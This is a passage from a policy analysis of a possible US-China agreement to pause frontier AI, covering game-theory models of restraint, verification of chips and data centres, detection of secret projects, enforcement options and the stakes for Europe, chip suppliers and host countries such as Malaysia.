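- **Between 1.6 and 8.9:** they are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust.
- **Above 8.9:** both pause, whatever the other does.

If the winner's advantage falls to 0.7, the two thresholds drop to 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier, because losing would hurt less.

A big lead creates a fourth possibility, in which the leader pauses and the follower races because it has less to lose and sees a chance to overtake. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both make the same choice, this happens for values of *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7.

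These thresholds are low for anyone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, since human extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good. The 15% is harder to accept. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, and neither government has endorsed anything like it. Roussel and colleagues also think the conditions for a pause are limited today but improving, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. These are better evidence of what researchers and voters think than of what Trump or Xi thinks.

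The model's "pause" is less strict than a ban. A country that pauses can still win, so pausing resembles careful development more than giving up superintelligence. The model also leaves out verification, although a country in a stag hunt needs some reason to trust its rival.

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Verification would begin with each government declaring its data centres and the chips in them. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres owned by big companies hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress. Inspectors could therefore ignore laptops and small companies' servers.

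Each side would then check the other's declaration against sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Plan A team thinks investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips with customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to their owners, and has located the buildings that house 15% of them. Governments should do much better, because they could demand company records and Epoch AI looked only for large sites, but nobody has yet shown that they could reach 98.5%.

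China would have particular trouble proving that it had no secret project, even if it sincerely wanted an agreement, because it has many smuggled chips. Kokotajlo points out that Beijing itself may not know where they all are. He favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

New chips are easier to count. Few companies make advanced chips and their memory, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. If a government refused to let inspectors into a factory, the agreement could require it to stop production there. Washington would need access to the Chinese plants that make Huawei's chips, and Beijing would need access to TSMC's plants.

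Koopmanschap and Barten think this part of an agreement could work well with today's supply chain. If it did, the two countries would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because neither could hide new ones afterward.

### Checking what the chips are doing

The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, so inspectors would also have to check how companies used them. One method is to limit the speed of the connections between chips, because chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users mostly send out text. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would do this. At 10 megabytes a second, sending one byte for each of a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours. But developers are finding ways to train models with less communication, so the limit might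 have to fall over time.

Another method is to record what goes in and out of the chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using devices called network taps to copy the traffic, while the operator commits to a record that it cannot later change. Inspectors pick parts of the record at random and run the same work again on computers cut off from the outside world. If the results do not match, the chips were doing something other than the recorded work.

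Random checks can catch large-scale cheating cheaply. If inspectors re-run one record in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one of *k* false records is

1 − 0.999^k

which is 63% for 1,000 false records and more than 99% for 5,000. Serious training would probably leave many more than that.

Both sides have to trust the equipment, but neither the US nor China would trust a chip made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a whole group of chips connects to the outside world, using a method that doesn't require a processor both sides trust.

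*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says foreign inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. Chips that report their own location would need better protection against tampering before they could be used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes inspections as ready for use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form of audit, which combines surprise visits with destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

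Governments could practise verification by enforcing export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests asking foreign buyers to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, because a buyer who had resold those chips could not return them. IFP, an American think tank, wants CAISI and industry to build test equipment and a complete data centre whose use outsiders can verify.

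Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion in total. He also estimates that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $32 million to $320 million for OpenAI's $32 billion site in Abilene. Chip buyers might pay a few per cent more, according to a guess in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which also notes that the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. At that rate, about a month of normal progress would offset a 3% increase.

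Losing secrets could be a bigger problem for governments than paying for monitoring equipment. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance also reveals too much. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because they think governments could keep military AI in separate data centres and let inspectors into the ones used for training. But a company's training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and inspectors who understood enough to catch cheating would probably learn some of them.

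Plan A avoids this problem by making companies publish their research. Kokotajlo argues that rival companies would also catch violations sooner than visiting auditors would, because they could read the data centres' activity logs as soon as they were published. A dishonest company could work unobserved for weeks between monthly audits.

### Looking for what nobody declared

Intelligence agencies would search for undeclared sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. If each did 10¹⁵ calculations a second, together they would do 10¹⁹. They would need

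- 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, for 10²⁴ calculations
- 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, for 10²⁶ calculations.

In just over a day, a site near the smallest size that satellites can reliably find could exceed the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. In about four months, it could match a recent frontier training run.

Agencies would also look at electricity use, equipment purchases and where AI researchers work. An insider could reveal a site that satellites had missed, so most proposals include protection for whistleblowers. But a small site has few employees who could report it, and someone exposing a secret state project might not trust that state's promise of protection.

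Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous AI requires less computing power. They also find that most proposals cover monitoring declared sites in more detail than finding hidden chips.

Kokotajlo thinks a small secret project would matter less than this suggests. His team imagined one under a Chinese hydroelectric dam and estimated how quickly it could progress. He argues that if 1% of the world's computing power could produce superintelligence in two years, the declared projects could do so within months. They could therefore stay ahead of a secret rival while going more slowly than they would in a race.

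This reasoning fits Plan A because the plan lets declared projects advance. Under a complete ban on progress, a secret project would eventually overtake everyone else. Kokotajlo accepts that such a project could become dangerous over decades.

### How long would an agreement hold?

Discovering a secret project is useful only if there is still time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time there would be. Gan imagines that a leader and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it takes 12 months to catch the paused leader. It needs longer than six months because it makes most of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. The leader's response time is these 12 months minus the time it needs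 to restart its own development.

In Gan's main example, each country's payoff is

- 2.5 if both hold back
- 3.2 if it secretly races and the other does not respond
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it holds back while the other races.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each country needs a reason not to cheat. Monitoring discovers secret projects at an average rate of *m* a month, which gives a 1 − e^(−mw) chance of discovering one within *w* months. If the leader finds out in time, it resumes development and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

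2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (chance of discovery) + 3.2 × (chance of no discovery)

This requires a 32% chance of discovery, which means *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383. With 12 months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.032.

Each country pays 27 × *m* for monitoring. It gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the agreement, so it will pay for an *m* of at most 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056. Dividing 0.383 by this limit gives a critical window of 6.9 months. If a country has less time than that to respond, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

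When the agreement starts, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, which is longer than the critical window. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if the cheating starts after a year and 5.7 months if it starts after two. It drops below the critical window at month 18.9.

| Monitoring cost | Time to restart | Catch-up time needed | Agreement can last until |
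|---|---|---|---|
| Half | None | 3.4 months | Month 31.8 |
| Baseline | None | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Baseline | 2 months | 8.9 months | Month 10.9 |
| Double | None | 13.8 months | It cannot start |

If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need 13.8 months to respond but have only 12, even on the first day. If it costs half as much, the agreement remains possible through month 31.8. After that, the follower could not catch up before the pause ended, so Gan's calculation no longer applies.

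Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The response time would shrink under a wide range of assumptions, but the result depends heavily on how long it is at the start. In the main example, the follower's own research is as productive as it would be with about 2% of the leader's computing power, whereas China has 11% to 14% of America's. In the two variants closest to China's share, the follower has the equivalent of roughly 7% and 18%, and the agreement lasts until month 8.0 and month 2.5, respectively.

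Other changes would give the countries longer. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, but it has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which implies a doubling every nine months. If the follower also promised to match the leader's safety research, and the leader could check that it did, cooperation in the main example would last until month 25.5, because it would be safer and therefore worth more.

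The United States might cheat too. If 12 months of secret progress would give it a decisive lead, Gan's agreement would last only until month 12.4.

Deterring a government that weighs the odds is also easier than ruling out cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a cheater would still have a 68% chance of not being discovered in time. Cutting that to 5% at the start would require an *m* of 0.25 and cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. Leaders who fear permanent defeat might refuse to sign without that much certainty.

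### Why better algorithms leave less time

A better algorithm has much the same effect as extra chips. In Gan's model, both countries' AI stays frozen during the pause and only their computing power grows. If the follower found a method that made its chips twice as productive in research, it would gain as much as it would from six months of chip growth, and the agreement in the main example would end around month 13 instead of month 19.

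Better algorithms also make hidden sites more dangerous. If a new method cut the computing needed for a frontier training run to a tenth, the site with 10,000 chips would need 12 days instead of 116. A site with only 1,000 chips could finish the run in 116 days, and it would be far harder to find.

Breakout time is how long a group would need to build superintelligence once it started trying. *Article VII*, a commentary on a draft treaty, notes that destroying chips would lengthen breakout time as long as algorithms did not improve, because a cheater would first have to make new chips, which would be slow and conspicuous. The commentary still favors keeping the chips and monitoring them, so that people can go on using AI.

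Nobody can destroy an algorithm that people already know. In Kokotajlo's illustration, a project that was a year away from superintelligence when the countries signed in 2029 might be only a month away by 2033, with more chips and better methods.

### What could a government do about a breach?

The timings below are rough.

| Response | Time to take effect | Would it be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and a surprise inspection | Days to weeks | Yes, if the other side cooperates |
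| Resuming development | Weeks to months | Yes, if the breach is found early |
| Tariffs | Weeks to months | Only for minor breaches |
| Withholding rare earths | Weeks | Perhaps, but they would not stop training |
| Withholding chips | Months to years | No, since the cheater already has chips |
| Disabling declared data centres | Minutes to days | Yes, but not against hidden sites |
| Sabotage or military attack | Hours to weeks | Yes, at the risk of war |

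A government that suspected cheating would be wise to ask the other side about it first, because its evidence could be wrong. In Gan's model, every reported violation is real, but actual inspectors would raise false alarms. The government could ask through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, though they have not said that the channel should cover suspected cheating.

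Resuming development is the simplest serious response to cheating, but the other side has to believe the threat. In Gan's main example the threat is believable, because a country gets a payoff of 1.0 by racing against a cheater and only 0.6 by continuing to wait. In a more dangerous version, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather wait than race. The follower would know this and could cheat without fear of a response. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. Fear of superintelligence can therefore make an agreement harder to enforce, even though it makes countries more willing to sign one.

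Trade penalties are most useful when the two governments disagree about what is dangerous, as in the dispute over a training method in *AI 2040*. Washington might respond with tariffs or tighter export controls, though Beijing could answer by withholding rare earths. A government that expected to gain a decisive military advantage within months would probably accept the economic damage and keep going.

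Disabling data centres would be fast enough to stop a breakout at a declared site. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo, objected that a government might not dare to do it, because its rival would probably retaliate and both economies would suffer. Kokotajlo accepts that governments might back down if the danger looked uncertain. Disabling declared data centres would also not stop a hidden site, and might even help whoever ran it by removing competitors.

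Governments would then be left with sabotage or a military attack. Katzke and Futerman think fear of such a conflict may be enough to stop countries from cheating. This is plausible if both sides understand the danger and expect to be caught. But a country that had hidden its project well might not expect to be caught, and an attack on its territory could lead to nuclear war.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, even the Plan A team puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Friedman's main objection is that being able to see what a rival is doing does not create the political will to act on it.

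Governments could keep chips, staff and plans ready to restart AI development. In Gan's main example, cutting the restart time from two months to nothing lets the agreement last eight months longer. But the same readiness would let a country cheat just as quickly, so its rival might see these preparations as the beginning of a breakout.

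## What would the rest of the world give and get?

Other countries control much of what a bargain between Washington and Beijing would need, including the machines that make chips, a European market that buys more from China than the United States does, and many of the data centres that Chinese companies rent. Most of these countries would gain less from a deal than the United States would. Washington could probably keep the support of the few chip-supplying countries by compensating their companies. Europe would have little reason to import more Chinese goods so that American laboratories could keep their lead. The countries that host and buy AI mostly want to keep dealing with both powers.

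### What the chip suppliers could block

The Netherlands matters most for chipmaking machines. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has required licences for many of the older immersion machines too. ASML's revenue was about €33 billion in 2025. If China provides a fifth of that, a complete ban on sales there would cost the company €6 billion to €7 billion a year in revenue. The MATCH Act would cost ASML less, because it could keep some Chinese sales.

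The Dutch have also experienced Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 their government issued an order taking control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and within weeks European carmakers were running short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended the order in November.

Japanese companies dominate the market for machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals, and they make most of the chemicals. Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, still made about 40% of its sales in China in the year to March 2025, so it has proportionally more to lose than ASML.

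South Korea could cut off supplies of high-bandwidth memory, but China and the United States can both hurt its companies. Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in the Chinese cities of Xi'an and Wuxi, and they need US permission to bring American tools into those factories.

Taiwan could stop TSMC from making chips for any Chinese customer, which would cost the company roughly a tenth of its revenue. Taiwan's bigger worry is that the US might make concessions over Taiwan to get a deal. In Wu Xinbo's version of the bargain, Washington would press Taiwan not to move towards independence. A Taiwanese government that expected such a deal would have less reason to help enforce it.

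### What Europe's market would add

China sold about $560 billion of goods to the European Union in 2025, a third more than it sold to the United States, according to Chinese customs figures. An offer of market access would therefore be much larger if it included Europe. Extra exports worth 1% of China's economy, or roughly $200 billion a year, would raise US imports from China by nearly half if they all went to the United States. If Europe joined and the extra exports were split in proportion to current sales, each would import only about a fifth more from China, and Europe would take about $115 billion.

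It would be hard to persuade Europeans to accept that, because Europe already imported over €300 billion more in goods from China than it exported there in 2024. European carmakers and machine builders compete directly with Chinese ones, and many of the goods that American tariffs kept out in 2025 went to other markets.

European governments also disagree. When they voted in October 2024 on extra duties for Chinese electric cars, ten were in favour, five were against and twelve abstained. The duties took effect because EU law requires a large majority to block them. They are a legal remedy for subsidies, so the European Commission cannot simply trade them away. It can, however, let a carmaker promise a minimum price instead of paying them. The EU could also offer easier terms for Chinese factories, since its proposed conditions on large investments leave room to negotiate.

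Beijing has some reason to doubt a European promise. The EU and China finished negotiating an investment agreement in December 2020, but the European Parliament froze it five months later after China imposed sanctions on several of its members.

In return, Europe would get a guaranteed supply of magnets from China. European factories need them as badly as American ones do, and the guarantee would be worth a lot to Germany in particular. But Europe could seek that guarantee in its own talks with Beijing, without asking China to give up anything in AI.

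### Would Europe pay for an American lead?

If China left frontier AI, American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain the most commercially. Europeans would be safer if the deal slowed a dangerous race, but they would lose the Chinese competition that holds American prices down and depend more on models that Washington can cut off.

In June 2026, Anthropic followed a Commerce Department directive and blocked foreigners from its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after launching them. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* explains that Anthropic could not single out foreigners on a shared cloud service, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic has since released newer versions of Fable, but the episode alarmed American allies.

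The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) quotes Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, as saying that Europe and Canada could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, his government had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and the European Commission had proposed its own measures to support European AI.

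Leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies met in Evian, France, three days after the cut-off. Several delegations asked the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to the best American models. Such access would help G7 countries strengthen their cyber-defences against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

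Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the idea as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. The G7 leaders discussed it without adopting it, though French President Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks, as Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the United States and Europe shared an interest in letting people and companies use the best models safely (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026).

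A scheme like this would make Europe more willing to help preserve the American lead, since Europe would share in it. But Europe would be opening its market in exchange for a permission that Washington could quickly withdraw, which is worth much less than a contractual right. Europe would have a better reason to make concessions for mutual restraint, which would protect Europeans from a dangerous system whichever country built it.

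### Malaysia's data centres

The November 2026 rule on rented chips shows how American policy can hurt a country that hosts AI. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Its 117 data centres have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026). That is within the range Epoch AI expects for all American AI data centres in late 2027, though the Malaysian figure is a maximum and includes ordinary cloud computing.

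In the first nine months of 2026, data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved, or about $30 billion. American companies were the largest foreign investors overall, with about RM60 billion, compared with RM38 billion from China. But much of the planned computing capacity was for Chinese customers. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity and reserved half the capacity for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might never materialise. He is a single unnamed source, and others in the industry expected data centres that serve social media and online shops to suffer less.

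Banks had become cautious even before the rule. On 13 November, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled during the smuggling investigation.

The Malaysian government has mostly cooperated. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rule, asked Washington to clarify it and promised to notify all 117 approved projects of the details (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities on 24 November, the ministry directed operators not to host them or rent them space. Malaysia is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and how they use powerful chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia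 weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law could help verify compliance with a larger agreement.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. He would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). His answer concerned chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule mainly covers chips brought into the country, so it is unclear how hard Malaysia would press Chinese customers who rent computing power.

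### Other countries that use both

Besides Malaysia, the November rule singled out Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It did not single out India or any Gulf state, although Gulf buyers had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023.

The Gulf states offer money, energy and friendly governments in return for chips. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, removed Huawei equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In 2026 Washington relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline carried by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Gulf buyers of American chips can still use Chinese models. The Saudi oil company Aramco said in 2025 that it was running DeepSeek in its own data centre.

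India has banned hundreds of Chinese apps since 2020, but its technology minister said in early 2025 that Indian servers would host DeepSeek's model. Later that year, Google and Microsoft promised $32.5 billion for data centres and related infrastructure in India. TikTok plans a large data centre in Ceará, in north-eastern Brazil. Brazil has the world's second-largest known reserves of rare earths, after China's, which gives the United States a reason to treat it well.

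All these countries can combine American chips with Chinese models because open weights run on any suitable hardware. A bargain that made them choose between the two countries' technology would take away this option, so they would want compensation.

### The American and Chinese offers

Both powers are trying to win these countries over, and CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes Southeast Asia as a growing focus for both. The main American offer is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of American companies assemble complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications, and the government helps them find buyers and financing. The programme suits a country that wants a working system and can pay for it.

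China's offer is cheaper and open to more countries. On 17 June 2026, the day the G7 summit ended, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new organisation for AI cooperation (Stan, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026).

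Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature approved it on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. By 9 November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The ministry said it was still working to get the organisation running, Xinhua reported.

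SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, lists the first 37 members of China's organisation. They include Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, three of the five countries that Washington named in its November rule. India, Singapore, Thailand, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list, nor is any main chip supplier or EU country.

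SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these members have nearly half of the world's land and people. Their share of the world's people is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China. Most of the other members have little AI technology of their own.

WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI with suppliers, and to support the United Nations. None of this would limit frontier models. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch and said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His objection would also apply to a bargain made by Washington and Beijing alone.

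So far the benefits look modest. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the places were split evenly among WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. Open-weight models are probably worth more to these countries than WAICO is. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, built a version of its model for Southeast Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, although Singapore is not on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

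| Offer | Who can take it | What they get | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners (under discussion in June) | Approved countries or companies | The best American models | Yes, at once |
| American AI Exports Program | Buyers of approved packages | Chips, equipment, models and services | Models and support, but not delivered chips |
| WAICO | Any country | Training, joint research, contacts with suppliers | Yes |
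| Chinese open-weight models | Anyone | Models about three months behind the best | Not after download |

The American offer is better for governments that need the most capable models, for instance to defend their networks, while the Chinese models are better for those that mainly fear losing access. Many governments will use both, and WAICO's members have not had to give up American technology to join.

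### Research ties

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) suggests that China's pull on other countries began well before these offers. The study examined almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021, and another 1.2 million that cite them, to find which countries write papers together and cite each other more often than their overall output would predict.

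Raw counts of joint papers would be misleading. In 2021 Italian researchers wrote 198 papers with French researchers, and Tunisian researchers wrote 52 with them. But France accounted for 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and 5% of Italy's, so the tie matters more to Tunisia. Gallo and colleagues therefore compared the real network with randomised versions in which each country kept, on average, its number of partners and joint papers. They counted a tie as significant if it was more than two standard deviations stronger than in the random networks.

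By this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries between 2017 and 2021, and China with 17. The trends since 2000 favour China more. Among the 30 countries that publish the most AI research, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both. Many others, including Australia, Brazil, Russia and Spain, moved towards China but not the United States. In this group, India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan also moved away from the United States.

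South Korea and Taiwan are on that last list, yet Washington depends on both to enforce its chip controls, so research ties are a poor guide to what a government will do. The study's data on AI papers also end in 2021, before the first broad chip controls and ChatGPT, and the pattern may have changed since. The study is more useful for identifying possible go-betweens. Gallo and colleagues think countries with growing ties to both powers could help keep AI rules compatible, and researchers in France, Japan or the Netherlands could plausibly help the two sides agree on common tests.

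### Why each country would rather others enforced it

Suppose ten countries could help enforce a bargain by refusing to sell China certain goods if it broke its promises. Suppose also that each country that takes part loses trade worth 3 units and adds security worth 1 unit to each of the ten, including itself.

- If all ten take part, each gets 10 − 3 = 7.
- If one drops out and the other nine continue, the one that left gets 9, and the others get 9 − 3 = 6.
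- If nobody takes part, each gets 0.

Every country does better by dropping out, whatever the others do, because it saves 3 and loses only 1. If they all reason this way, the deal collapses and each gets 0 instead of 7. One solution is to give the countries that take part a benefit that the others cannot have. In this example, the benefit would have to be worth more than 2 to each country that takes part.

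A country that nobody can replace has less reason to leave. If the deal would fail once ASML sold its best machines to China, the Netherlands would get 0 by leaving instead of 9. But it can also ask for a lot in return for staying, because the other nine countries would each lose 7 if it left. Controls on these machines are therefore easier to maintain than a trade embargo, which a dozen medium-sized economies could each weaken a little.

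Market access creates the opposite temptation, because each government would like China to export more, but to other countries. If Europe opened its market while Japan, India and Brazil kept their tariffs, European factories would face most of the competition, and the other countries would still benefit from whatever restraint China had promised.

### How a bargain might share the costs

None of the main American proposals for a bargain details what each of these countries would give and get. The following division is one possibility.

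| Group | What it gives | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | Controls on machines, memory and chips | Compensation for lost sales, and help if China retaliates |
| Europe | Lower barriers to some Chinese goods and factories | A contractual right to American models, and a secure supply of magnets |
| Hosts | Inspections of their data centres | Licences to serve Chinese customers, and more investment |
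| Other buyers of AI | No resale of restricted chips | Cheap access to models, and a say in the rules |

Paying the chip suppliers would be fairly cheap. Replacing all of ASML's Chinese revenue would cost about 1% of what four American technology companies plan to spend in 2026. But the payments would look like a subsidy for a rich company, and they could not replace what ASML's engineers learn from a large customer.

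Europe's right to use American models would need a long notice period and a penalty for breaking it, since Washington has already shown how fast it can cut off access. Europe could also open its market in stages as China meets its commitments, and keep the power to limit sudden surges in imports.

Countries that host data centres may have the most to gain, because licences to rent chips, subject to inspection, to Chinese companies would let Malaysia keep its customers. The November rule allows such licences but currently burdens local operators more than their American competitors.
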